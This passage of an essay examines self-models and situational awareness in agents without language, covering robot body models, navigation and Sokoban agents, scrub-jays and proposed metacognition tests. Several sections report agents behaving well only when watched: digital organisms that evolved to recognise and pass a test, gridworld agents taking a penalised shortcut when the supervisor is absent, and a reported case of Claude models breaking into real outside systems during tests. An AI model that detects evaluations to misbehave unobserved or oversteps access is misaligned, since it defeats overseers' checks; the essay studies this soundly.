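The difference in body plans could be due to chance, but the difference after the damage is clearer. The true length of the damaged leg was 9.7 cm. With the new model, the software found a different gait, and the robot could move forwards again.

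This is a clear case of a self-model, because the model changed when the leg did and the robot used it to walk. An ordinary value function would have to relearn case by case after such a change, but Bongard and colleagues' software had to change only one leg length to update its predictions for every gait. The designers made this easier by supplying the simulator and by letting the software change only the size of the limbs, not their arrangement, after the damage.

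*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot with a model that takes a point in space and the robot's current state, such as its joint angles, and predicts whether any part of its body occupies that point. The model doesn't use a list of limbs. To reach around a post, the robot can check in advance whether a planned pose would put part of its arm where the post is. The model was accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace. It also allowed the robot to detect, locate and recover from damage.

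*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes a model trained on video of two four-jointed arms moving at random. The model learned to predict each arm's three-dimensional shape. After more training on frames of only the tool at the end of one arm, it could predict the position of that tool alone.

This kind of training does not require the model to distinguish the robot's own body from others. Given film and joint angles from a different arm, the same network would learn the shape of that arm instead. The model is a *self*-model because the robot uses it to control the body it describes. A young animal has a harder problem, because it also sees other bodies and has to find out which one it controls. DeGrazia describes an infant who solves this by touch. When she grabs her foot, she feels it in both her hand and her foot, but when she grabs a block, she feels it only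 in her hand.

### Maps in the memory of agents that cannot see

An agent's location is also a feature of the agent, though a map of its surroundings is mostly about the world. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained RL agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses without vision, hearing or touch. Each agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It had a recurrent memory but no component designed for maps.

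In houses they had never been in before, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time. Their efficiency score was 63%, where 100% means always taking the shortest path and 0% means never arriving. They mostly followed walls. A simple program that also follows walls scored only 46%, even though it was told the better direction at each wall. When the agents could remember only the latest observation, they almost never arrived. Performance kept improving until their memory covered about 1,000 steps.

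When an agent had reached its goal, the researchers then copied its final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories. The second agent started from the same place as the first, cut out detours and scored 85%. Not all of this improvement came from the memory, because a second agent with an empty memory scored about 72%, and one given the memory of an untrained network did no better. The transplanted memory was equally useful for the journey back to the start, so it was not just a list of turns to repeat.

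The agents' memory also contained rough floor plans. A decoding network used this memory to predict where the open floor was, including in places the agent had never visited. The overlap between predicted and actual floor averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that could see. They suspect that vision allows simpler solutions, so training doesn't force the agent to build a map.

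A sensor gave these agents their position, so they didn't have to learn it, but they did learn something about the effects of their own actions. They had no collision sensor, so the only sign of hitting a wall was that their position changed less than usual when they tried to move forward. Whether the last action had caused a collision could be decoded from the memory by a probe with 98% accuracy. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. DeGrazia reports a theory that animals evolved a unified model of themselves partly to solve the similar problem of distinguishing changes they cause from changes in the world.

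The collision signal clearly meets the first condition for a self-model. The agents' wall-following suggests that it meets the second, but the researchers did not alter those ten numbers to see whether the behaviour changed.

### Reading and changing an agent's plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made that kind of change to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent had learned the game by model-free RL, without being given a transition model or a search procedure. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and updates these numbers three times before each move.

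To test whether these numbers encoded what the agent would do later, the researchers let it play 3,000 puzzles. They labelled each square by the direction in which the agent next stepped onto it (up, down, left or right), or as "never" if it did not step there again. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the square's 32 numbers. For each label, the probe multiplies each number by that label's weight for it and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total.

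Suppose each square had only two numbers, and the probe's weights were (1, 0) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "never". A square with the numbers (1, 0) would score 1 for "left" and −1 for "never", so the probe would predict that the agent would step left onto that square.

A probe might succeed by solving the puzzle itself, even if the agent had encoded nothing. Bush and colleagues therefore trained similar probes on the picture of the grid, and these did much worse. A second set of probes could predict the direction in which the agent would push a box off each square. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

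The agent developed its paths gradually, extending them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It dropped routes that would not work, such as one that required it to stand somewhere it could not reach. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, the paths predicted its later actions more accurately. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route.

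Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these paths by changing them. In the invented example, adding the weights for "never" to the square's numbers gives (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1). "Left" now scores 0 and "never" scores 1, so the network represents the square as one the agent will not enter. In 200 puzzles where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, they added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In 200 other puzzles, they made similar changes to the route for a box. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the longer route, which it would not normally take.

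| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights were about as large as the real ones, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network. The encoded paths therefore meet both conditions for a self-model. They covary with the agent's coming moves, and changing them changes the moves. They also represent what the agent will do rather than the best solution to the puzzle, since after the change the agent had a worse route encoded and followed it.

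It is less clear whether the agent represents these moves as its own. Bush and colleagues also gave the network puzzles with boxes and targets but no player. It still formed paths from the boxes to the targets, although some later disappeared, and the researchers can't explain why. These paths seem to represent where each box will go, regardless of who pushes it. But the network had never been trained on puzzles without a player, so it may have responded as if one were there. The examples show only the paths for boxes, and the paths for the agent's own steps would be a better test.

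DeGrazia would not call such a plan a conscious intention, because he thinks it makes no sense to have a conscious intention without recognising it as one. A self-model doesn't require that much, but a planner that represents future moves without representing whose they are has only a very limited model of itself. This agent didn't need a richer one in Sokoban, where nothing else moves unless the agent pushes it. In a two-player game, an agent that confused its own future moves with its opponent's would lose.

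## Situational awareness without words

The Sokoban agent encodes where it will go next, but nothing suggests it has any information about why it is solving puzzles or whether someone is testing it. Researchers who study language models count such information as part of situational awareness, and most of their methods for detecting it depend on text.

### How much the usual definition takes from text

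Laine and colleagues proposed a widely cited definition of situational awareness in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises it as a system understanding what it is and what it can do, recognising circumstances such as testing or deployment (its use in the real world), and acting rationally on this knowledge. The definition doesn't mention language, but the tests require it. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), Laine and colleagues' benchmark has over 13,000 questions and tests models on their answers and on how they follow instructions. One item tells the model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not, so it can't be used to test a table tennis robot that has no language.

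An earlier definition of situational awareness depends on text both for the knowledge it requires and for its tests. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) require a model to know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, to recognise which of these stages it is in, and to know that these facts apply to itself. They expect language models to learn about their development from papers, textbooks and code.

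Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, divide situational awareness into four functions, each of which they test with written items.

| Function | What the model has to do | What a version without text would need |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | Work out what caused what in a passage | Events the agent can observe or bring about |
| Dynamic planning | Plan how to rearrange blocks from a description | A picture of the blocks |
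| Misuse understanding | Choose appropriate behaviour in a described situation | Some grasp of what people consider misuse |
| Stage judgement | Judge whether a passage comes from an evaluation, from deployment or from another stage | Signs of the stage in the agent's own observations |

Agents without language can already do some of this. The Sokoban agent plans, and the blind navigation agents detect their own collisions. But planning and causal inference are mostly about the world, so success at them is weak evidence that an agent knows its own circumstances. Stage judgement is more relevant, but it seems to depend heavily on reading. When Li and colleagues gave part of the benchmark to 36 people, stage judgement was the only function on which the median model beat them, probably because models have read far more test questions than people.

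An agent that knows what a test is may still fail to recognise one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, suggests breaking situational awareness into components that are easier to study, such as telling inputs from different stages of training apart. For agents without language, it helps to separate three abilities:

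- telling one kind of circumstance from another;
- representing a circumstance as one's own;
- understanding what training, testing and developers are.

A smoke alarm can distinguish smoke from clean air without having either of the other abilities. Most of the evidence from nonverbal systems is also about distinguishing circumstances, and it matters whether evolution, learning or the individual is responsible for the distinction.

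### Jays that hide their food again

Western scrub-jays bury food and steal what other jays have buried. In an experiment published in 2001, jays hid wax worms in trays of sand, either in view of another jay or in private. Three hours later, each bird got its tray back, along with a new one. In private, it could then eat the worms it dug up or hide them again. The experiment used three groups of seven birds, which differed in the experience they had gained in an earlier study.

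| Earlier experience | Share of recovered worms hidden again, after being watched | After hiding in private |
|---|---|---|
| Had watched others hide food and stolen it | 44% | 6% |
| Had stolen food without seeing others hide it | 44% | 9% |
| Had watched others hide food but never stolen it | 10% | 6% |

The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant only for the groups that had stolen food. These birds also chose mostly new hiding places after being watched. Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, repeat the conclusion that only jays with experience of stealing hide their food again, though "mainly" would fit the numbers better than "only".

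In a further test, birds from the first group filled one tray while another jay watched and another tray in private, one straight after the other. When they later got both trays back, they re-hid 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray, but only 4% of those from the private one. Each bird had to tell the trays apart itself, because neither evolution nor earlier learning could have supplied the information about which tray the other jay had seen. Experience of stealing seems to affect whether the bird acts on that information.

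van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, showed that a simulated bird could produce the same pattern without remembering that it had been watched. An onlooker makes the simulated bird stressed, and stress makes it hide food more often, so it moves some worms during the first session. It later remembers hiding food in more places than actually contain any. When it searches the empty ones, the failures cause more stress, and it hides more food again. To explain the effect of stealing, they suggest that only birds that have stolen know that trays can move between cages, so only they find a neighbour threatening.

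Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested whether stress explains why jays re-hide their food. Each of eight jays hid peanuts in a single tray in two sessions, one watched and one private, and marks on the peanuts showed which session they came from. The birds later re-hid a larger share of the peanuts they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden in private. Stress from finding an empty site should have made them re-hide neighbouring peanuts from both sessions equally. In a second experiment, Thom and Clayton emptied the trays themselves, but the loss did not make the birds hide more food. These results are strong evidence against the stress model.

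The scrub-jay results don't show that a jay thinks about what the onlooker knows. A jay might put itself in the onlooker's place, or it might have learned to move food after being watched. *After 150 years of watching* points out that both accounts rely on the same past experience. The samples are also small, and related findings have been hard to replicate. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments, including replications, on whether Eurasian jays adjust what they hide, and where, to what an onlooker wants and can see. The experiments found little evidence that the birds do. They tested a different species and a different behaviour, so they don't refute the scrub-jay results, but they are a reason to want larger studies.

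### Organisms that evolved to pass a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes digital organisms that evolved to tell a test environment from their normal one. These organisms, studied by the biologist Charles Ofria, are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to prevent such improvements so that he could study something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

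Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they recognised these inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly afterwards.

Each organism responded to its inputs but had not learned what they meant. Mutations produced organisms that responded in different ways, and the test deleted those that copied quickly during testing. Over many generations, this favored organisms that responded to the test's inputs by copying more slowly, although no organism needed any information about deletion.

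Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. Copying rates kept rising, though more slowly, because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow during the test and, if it survived, could still perform the task later. This second strategy involves no discrimination, since the organism behaves in the same random way everywhere. A system that behaves differently after a test has therefore not necessarily recognised it, because the test may have selected systems that happened to behave well at the time.

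### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

In RL agents, trial-and-error learning can do what selection did for Ofria's organisms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal. The direct route crosses a yellow tile. In half of the episodes a supervisor is present, and the agent loses 30 points if it steps on the tile. In the other half there is no penalty, although the designers still want the agent to avoid the tile. The agent can observe whether the supervisor is present.

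According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the shortcut earns 47 points without the supervisor and 17 with it, while the detour earns 41. An agent that takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent averages 44, which is 3 more than always taking the detour. Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of deep RL agent, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

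These agents used networks without memory, so they could respond only to the current picture. Over many episodes, they learned to react to a marker in the picture that distinguished the two circumstances. If the penalty had applied when the marker was missing, the agents could have learned the opposite habit just as well. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, although in the cars engineers had built in the ability to distinguish tests from normal driving.

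The agents' behaviour depends on the marker being visible. Suppose the supervisor is present with probability q, but the agent can't tell when. The shortcut then earns 47 − 30q on average. If q is above 0.2, this is less than the 41 earned by the detour, so an agent that maximises its reward would always take the detour. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which random inspections give the agent a constant reason to behave as if someone were watching.

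Later work shows that good behaviour in this grid can also come from a failure to discriminate. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learned from human feedback with the supervisor always present. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent still took the best safe route in 96 of 100 trials and walked into a wall in the other four. It had never experienced an unsupervised episode, so it had not learned that the tile could be harmless. The four failures suggest that, to the agent, the missing marker was only a confusing change in the picture.

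*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained in the same grid also take the shortcut, but for a different reason. They head straight for the goal from the start and never discover the safe route.

### Working out a circumstance that nothing announces

Agents with memory can infer some facts about their situation that their current observations don't show. In *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) study agents that face one of many possible tasks without being told which. For example, a reward might lie in either the left or the right corner of a room and stay there for several episodes. An agent that has found the left corner empty should go right in the next episode, even though the room looks the same. Humplik and colleagues point out that this becomes an ordinary RL problem if the agent's observations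 also include a belief about the task, which is the probability of each possible task given the agent's experience so far. They train a separate part of the agent to estimate this belief, using information available only during training.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, looked for a belief about the current task in recurrent agents that had no separate component for it. These agents kept their memory from one episode to the next as long as the task stayed the same. For comparison, Alver and Precup trained other agents whose memory they erased after every episode, but gave them the task's identity from the second episode on. Both kinds of agent learned at a similar rate, reached a similar score and ended up behaving alike. This suggests that the first kind carried over a belief about which task they were in. The evidence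 is indirect, since similar behaviour can have different causes.

Such an agent resembles the jays more than the gridworld agents do. Training teaches it how to use experience, but it works out its current situation from what has just happened to it. In principle, it could also infer that it is being tested if tests differed from training in some way it could detect, but neither of these studies included such a difference. The ability is also somewhat fragile. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that recurrent agents are very sensitive to design choices, such as their starting settings and how much of the past their memory covers.

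### Whether the circumstance is the agent's own

An agent can know about a situation without knowing that it is in that situation. Berglund and colleagues give the example of the actor Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he doesn't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a language model could know how developers test language models without connecting this knowledge to the question it has been given. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes this as the difference between third-party and first-party understanding.

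An agent without language usually has the opposite problem. The gridworld agent learns only from its own episodes, and what it learns affects only its own actions, so it can't learn that supervisors watch agents in general and then fail to apply this to itself. This also means it has never had to distinguish its own situation from anyone else's, so there is little evidence that it represents the supervisor as watching *it*. Similarly, a navigation agent's record of its location guides that agent without having to refer to the agent.

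The distinction would matter if the grid contained two agents and the supervisor watched only one of them. An agent that took the detour whenever it saw a supervisor would lose points while the supervisor was watching the other agent. To avoid this, it would have to relate the supervisor's attention to its own position. Even then, it might need only a rule about which way the supervisor was facing, not a concept of itself.

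The jays are a better case, because being watched involves a relation between the bird, its food and an onlooker. A jay that has stolen has also been in the other role. Still, the jay could remember only that the food was watched, and not that it was watched itself. To test this, researchers could compare how the jay treats its own watched food with how it treats food it saw another bird hide in front of an onlooker. If the jay protects its own food because it was watched itself, it should treat the two differently, although it might also care less about another bird's food for other reasons.

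### The argument from missing experience

Someone could accept that an agent without language can recognise its circumstances and still deny that it could understand what they are. The argument runs as follows:

1. To understand that it is being trained or tested, an agent needs concepts such as training, testing and developer.
2. An agent can get these concepts only from text or speech.
3. A nonlinguistic agent has had no text or speech.
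4. So a nonlinguistic agent cannot understand that it is being trained or tested.

The third premise is true by definition. A thought experiment helps with the other two. Imagine an agent that runs through mazes and often comes to a blue door, where it can turn left or right. Engineers train it in the usual way but never erase its memory, which holds what it has seen, what it has done and what reward it got. Let p be its probability of turning left, and let a single adjustable number θ determine p:

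p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

After each left turn, a common training rule changes θ by

α(r − b)(1 − p)

where r is the reward, b is the average reward and α sets the size of the step. Suppose that p is 0.8, b is 0.5 and α is 1. If the agent turns left five times and gets nothing, p falls to about 0.69.

The agent can't observe θ, but it can remember its turns. It could notice that it turns left less often after left turns have gone unrewarded, even though the door looks the same. To predict its own turns accurately, it would have to learn something like the training rule. If the engineers then stopped training it, unrewarded turns would no longer have this effect. After five unrewarded left turns, it would still turn left in about 80 of the next 100 choices, whereas training would have reduced that to about 69. The gap is more than two standard deviations, so the agent would have fairly good evidence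 that its habits had stopped responding to its results. It would have detected a difference between training and deployment without words.

An agent that remembers five unrewarded left turns may turn right because of that memory, even if training has changed nothing. The agent would have to separate the effects of memory from the effects of training, for example by looking for changes that its memory can't explain. Training might also change how the network reads old memories, making the record the agent needs unreliable.

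Another of Leike and colleagues' grids shows that RL can at least take account of changes in an agent's own behaviour. The agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but the whisky makes it act randomly most of the time, so it reaches the gold much later. An agent whose value estimates assumed the best possible actions after drinking chose to drink, while one whose estimates were based on the actions it actually took avoided the whisky. The second agent's estimates reflected how badly it acted after drinking, but it had learned this for only one flask, and its input included whether it had drunk.

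The thought experiment supports the first premise only under some definitions of situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues' definition requires an agent to understand its development process as well as a human engineer does. The maze agent comes nowhere near that, so the premise is true on this definition. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) treats situational awareness as a spectrum from basic to advanced, which can be tested through behaviour. An agent that knew its habits changed with its results, and used this to predict what it would do, would have a basic form of it. Bermúdez's argument about language doesn't rule this out, because the agent can predict its habits without asking whether its beliefs are justified.

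The second premise is too strong. Training leaves traces in an agent's behaviour, so the agent could acquire at least part of the concept of training by observing itself. A concept of testing would be harder, because the results of a test often affect an agent only after the test is over, or affect only its successors. Ofria's organisms could not have learned about deletion by being deleted. An agent that could watch others might learn more, if it saw that those that behaved a certain way in one room never came back.

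What an agent could learn about its developers would depend on its surroundings. A robot with a camera might see people replace one of its legs and then find that it moves differently. It could learn that these people change its body, and perhaps predict when they will. It would be much harder for it to find out that they had built it, or why. An agent in a simulated maze would not see its developers at all.

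Existing agents are poorly suited to learning any of this. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes the usual design for learning across episodes, in which an agent keeps its memory during a run of episodes so that it can adapt without changing its network's parameters. Its memory therefore covers a period when training is not changing its habits, whereas the maze agent's memory would have to last across many rounds of training.

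### Differences without a trace or a reward

Even with a permanent memory, an agent could not learn everything about its circumstances. If the engineers pause the maze for a week between two steps, the next picture is the same as it would have been without the pause, so the agent cannot tell that a week has passed. It also cannot tell whether they are running a thousand copies of it, if the copies never affect one another.

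Bayes' rule makes this limit exact. If A and B are two hypotheses about the agent's circumstances, then

P(A | data)/P(B | data) = P(data | A)/P(data | B) × P(A)/P(B)

If each possible observation has the same probability under both hypotheses, whatever the agent does, then the first ratio on the right is 1, and no amount of experience will change the agent's odds.

The same limit applies to language models. Berglund and colleagues accept that a model may have no way to distinguish training from testing, and require it to do so only when that is possible. Text can still improve a model's initial guess. For example, a model that has read that companies run many copies of their models can reasonably guess that many copies of it exist. The maze agent has no comparable source of information, but neither it nor the language model could detect a particular copy that left no trace.

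The agent can see other differences but would earn no more reward by acting on them. If the penalty for the yellow tile were only 4 points when the supervisor is present, the shortcut would earn 43 points with the supervisor and 47 without. Both are more than the detour's 41, so the best policy would take the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A value function would still need to register the supervisor to predict whether the agent will get 43 or 47.

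An agent may not watch for changes if its training gave it no reason to. In Leike and colleagues' lava world, agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. They trained on a single layout, so they never needed to check where the bridge was. The researchers then moved the edges of the lake by one square. The agents could see the new layout, but they often ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into a wall, and their average scores fell to −72.5 and −78.5.

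An agent that learns to predict its observations has a reason to register more of its circumstances than one that learns only from reward. Berglund and colleagues similarly suggest that language models might come to represent what they are because this makes their model of the world more accurate. But this reason extends only to circumstances that affect what the agent has to predict. If the maze agent's reward counts only within the current maze, and it never has to predict its own turns in later mazes, knowing that training will change its habits improves neither its reward nor its predictions.

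## How to test a nonlinguistic agent for self-modelling

A fair test of self-modelling must make self-knowledge useful to the agent and rule out the simpler explanations that cast doubt on the animal experiments. The table lists six steps for testing an RL agent such as the dot-sorter.

| Step | Simpler explanation it removes | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare chosen trials with forced ones | The agent declines at random | Public cues, if some trials look harder than others |
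| 2. Repeat the same stimulus | The agent goes by a public cue, such as density | Values learned for the agent's own noisy readings |
| 3. Give no reward for declining in training | Direct rewards taught it when to decline | Avoidance of answers that tend to lose points |
| 4. Give it a new task with learning switched off | Values learned for particular stimuli | A cue that both tasks share |
| 5. Change the agent's skill and leave the task alone | Caution that depends only on the task and the reading | A rule for that kind of change, learned in training |
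| 6. Alter the agent's confidence signal | The signal has no effect on its choices | A signal that predicts reward rather than accuracy |

None of the RL agents described so far has gone through the whole sequence.

### Preparing the agent

As in animal experiments, the researcher should teach the agent to sort pictures before adding a decline button. The scoring must then make the button worth using. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining earns nothing. If p is the agent's chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so declining is better when p is below two thirds.

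An experiment with evolved networks shows why declining a test should earn nothing. In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) gave small neural networks a version of Hampton's memory test. A network received one of five patterns, such as 00001, and then a series of blanks. On two thirds of trials, it could decline the test for a reward of 0.3. If it did not or could not decline, it had to pick out the pattern from all five, for a reward of 1 if it was right. The networks that earned the most became the parents of the next generation.

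On 50 of every 300 trials, Yamato and colleagues' networks received no pattern to remember and earned the full reward of 1 for declining. Because the networks evolved under this direct reward, their declining is much weaker evidence than the same behaviour in Hampton's monkeys, which declined such trials without any practice.

The second step also needs preparation, because many networks are deterministic. If nothing inside the agent varies, it will process identical pictures the same way. Adding randomness only when the agent selects an action doesn't help. If the network always gives the correct button a probability of 0.75 and a random draw then selects the button, the agent will be wrong on a quarter of trials, but nothing inside the network will distinguish those trials from the others. The noise has to enter before the network reaches its decision. Yamato and colleagues added a little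 noise to every neuron, which would also work for the dot-sorting agent.

### A calculation on identical pictures

Suppose the researcher shows the agent the same dense picture 2,000 times. On 1,000 trials it has to answer, and it gets 750 right (75%). On the other 1,000 it may decline. It declines 300 and gets 595 of the remaining 700 right (85%).

If the extra button doesn't affect how well the agent sees, the agent would have got about 750 of the second 1,000 trials right had it answered them all. It got 595 right, so it would have got about 155 of the 300 declined trials right, or 52%, which is little better than guessing.

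The picture can't explain this, because it was always the same. An agent that used only the picture would stay at 75%. The researcher also has to keep other public cues constant, such as the time since the last trial and the rewards the agent has just received. Chance isn't a plausible explanation either, since the 10-point gap is about five times its standard error. With only 40 trials of each kind, roughly the number of hard trials each jay had in Loconsole and colleagues' study, the gap would be about equal to its standard error.

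The simple learner from the earlier example, which only averages its rewards, can still produce this result, because its readings of the same picture vary and it has learned which readings lead to losses. Suppose the picture lies 0.67σ from the boundary, so that noise puts the reading on the wrong side a quarter of the time. With these payoffs, the learner declines when its reading is within 0.43σ of the boundary. It would decline 27% of trials and get 82% of the rest right. If it were a little more reluctant to answer "sparse", and declined readings from −0.58σ to 0.43σ, it would match the agent's 30% and 85%.

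That reluctance exposes a flaw in repeating a single picture. If the picture were always dense, an agent that declined whenever it was about to answer "sparse" would get every chosen trial right. The researcher should therefore also repeat a matching sparse picture, on which that agent would get every chosen trial wrong. Across both pictures, the slightly reluctant learner would still get about 83% of its chosen trials right, well above 75%, so this control doesn't rule out the simple learner either.

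### A new task without new learning

To rule out the simple learner, the researcher can train the agent on two skills, such as sorting dots and remembering patterns, but offer the decline button only in the dot task. The researcher then freezes the network's connections and offers the button in the memory task, where averages learned for different dot densities don't help. If the agent immediately declines the memory trials it would have failed, it must be using something common to both tasks.

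That common factor could still be response competition, so the researcher should offer the choice before the answers appear, as Hampton did. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the network has never been given the button and a memory task together and might respond to the combination arbitrarily.

### Changing the agent's skill

If the agent has a model of its own abilities, a change in those abilities should affect its choices even when the task stays the same. Suppose the dot-sorting agent moves a pointer to press its buttons. The researcher adds motor noise, so that one press in five lands on the other answer, while presses on the decline button always succeed. If the agent's judgement of the picture is right with probability p, its press is now right with probability

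0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

When a reading gives the agent a 70% chance of judging correctly, answering used to gain 0.10 points on average. The chance of a correct press is now 62%, and answering loses 0.14 points on average, so the agent should decline. Answering now gains points on average only when the chance of judging correctly is above 78%. On the repeated pictures, an agent that used to decline 27% of trials should now decline about 46%. The simple learner with frozen connections would stay at 27%, because its readings of the pictures haven't changed.

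The agent needs some way to find out about its slips. The researcher could let it press buttons for a while, with no pictures and no rewards, and see where the pointer lands. With its connections frozen, the agent would have to keep this information in a recurrent memory. If it then became more cautious about the pictures, the change could not have come from losing points on them.

The test also needs a comparison in which the fault lies outside the agent. Here the pointer always lands where the agent aims it, but the apparatus registers the wrong answer one time in five. The best policy on that apparatus is the same as before. If the researcher then moves the agent to a different apparatus, an agent whose own movements slip should remain cautious, while one whose first apparatus was faulty should not. Experimenters have studied a similar distinction by having macaques choose between skill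 and luck, but they did not change the monkeys' skill.

In *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, Englund and Beran describe an experiment that comes closer to testing how animals deal with their own weaknesses. Food piled up in front of chimpanzees until they took some, which stopped the supply. Three of the four played with toys more when they could reach the food and had to hold back than when it piled up out of reach. Englund and Beran suggest that the chimpanzees had some awareness that they might fail to wait. But playing also got them more food when they could reach it and made no difference when they couldn't, so they may have learned from the rewards, and an experimenter can't switch off a chimpanzee's learning to find out.

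Current RL agents would probably fail a skill-change test unless their skill had varied during training. Even Sandbrink and colleagues' agents needed a built-in way to track errors in their own actions.

### Copies, records and agents that ought to fail

The calculation above had to infer how the agent would have done on the trials it declined. A researcher who can copy the agent exactly can measure this by letting one copy decline the trial and making another answer it, starting from the same internal state and with the same noise. Yamato and colleagues similarly scored their best network on tests it had declined. With a long delay, it got 34–36% of forced tests right (depending on the pattern), 76–84% of the tests it chose to take, and 18–22% of the tests it had declined. Guessing among five patterns gives 20%, so it declined when it knew almost nothing. The differences were similar for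 every pattern, which makes a public cue an unlikely explanation.

Researchers can also use copies of an agent to find out what would have happened. *Metacognition as modal cognition* (O'Neill, Lagnado and Fleming, 2025) uses the example of a person reporting whether a faint stimulus is present. Her internal signal is +1 with a stimulus and −1 without one, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and she reports a stimulus if the total is above 0. She therefore detects 84% of stimuli. Suppose there is no stimulus and the noise is −1.5, so the total is −2.5. With a stimulus and the same noise, the total would have been −0.5, and she would have missed it. The answer to "would I have seen it?" is therefore no on this trial, although it is usually yes.

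Nobody can rerun that moment in a person, but in a simulated agent a researcher can restore the same noise, add the stimulus, and see whether the agent detects it. If the agent could bet correctly on the outcome without having practised such bets, it would have to be using information about its processing on that trial, because a bet based on its average record would be the same every time.

A complete training record helps with the transfer test, because it shows whether a supposedly new task resembles anything the agent has encountered. Psychologists rarely know this much about an animal's past. The Animal-AI Environment that Voudouris and colleagues describe has more than 260,000 basic practice tasks, enough for researchers to teach an agent general skills while keeping whole families of tests out of its training.

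Researchers should also run the sequence on agents that ought to fail it. Englund and Beran recommend comparing species with animals that presumably can't introspect, such as pigeons, though they acknowledge that some experiments suggest pigeons can. With artificial agents, researchers can build the baselines themselves and know how they work. An agent that declines by density should fail at the second step, and the simple learner should fail at the fourth. If either passes, the test is flawed. Researchers can also use a statistical baseline. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Cai and colleagues shuffled the pairings between each monkey's answers and its confidence 2,000 times to see what scores an animal with no metacognition would get.

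Yamato and colleagues' work shows why behaviour alone isn't enough even with such baselines. In an earlier study, similar networks passed the test in two other ways. Some declined patterns that were hard to remember, which is a public cue. Others declined when their connections had changed a lot, which usually meant they had forgotten the pattern, but they did not check the memory itself.

The best network in the 2022 study, from one of ten evolutionary runs, checks its memory. It stores the pattern in the connections to one central neuron. When the network has to choose, all five input neurons receive the same value, and the central neuron's response depends on whether the memory is intact. If the memory has decayed, the response changes other connections so that the network declines.

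Yamato and colleagues argue that these changed connections represent the state of the memory, and that the network therefore has metamemory in the strictest sense. They accept that a simpler network could behave the same way without this representation, by checking its memory and declining directly. Both networks would be metacognitive under Shea and colleagues' definition, since both use a measure of the memory's state to control a decision. It is less clear that the extra stage between the check and the decision makes the first network a better candidate for self-knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if the network could also use the result of its check for other purposes, such as looking at the pattern again.

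### Finding a confidence signal and changing it

In a larger network, a researcher can look for a confidence signal by training a probe to predict the agent's errors. On a mixture of easy and hard pictures, the probe might succeed just by reading how close each picture is to the boundary. The researcher should test it on the repeated pair of pictures, where that information doesn't help predict errors.

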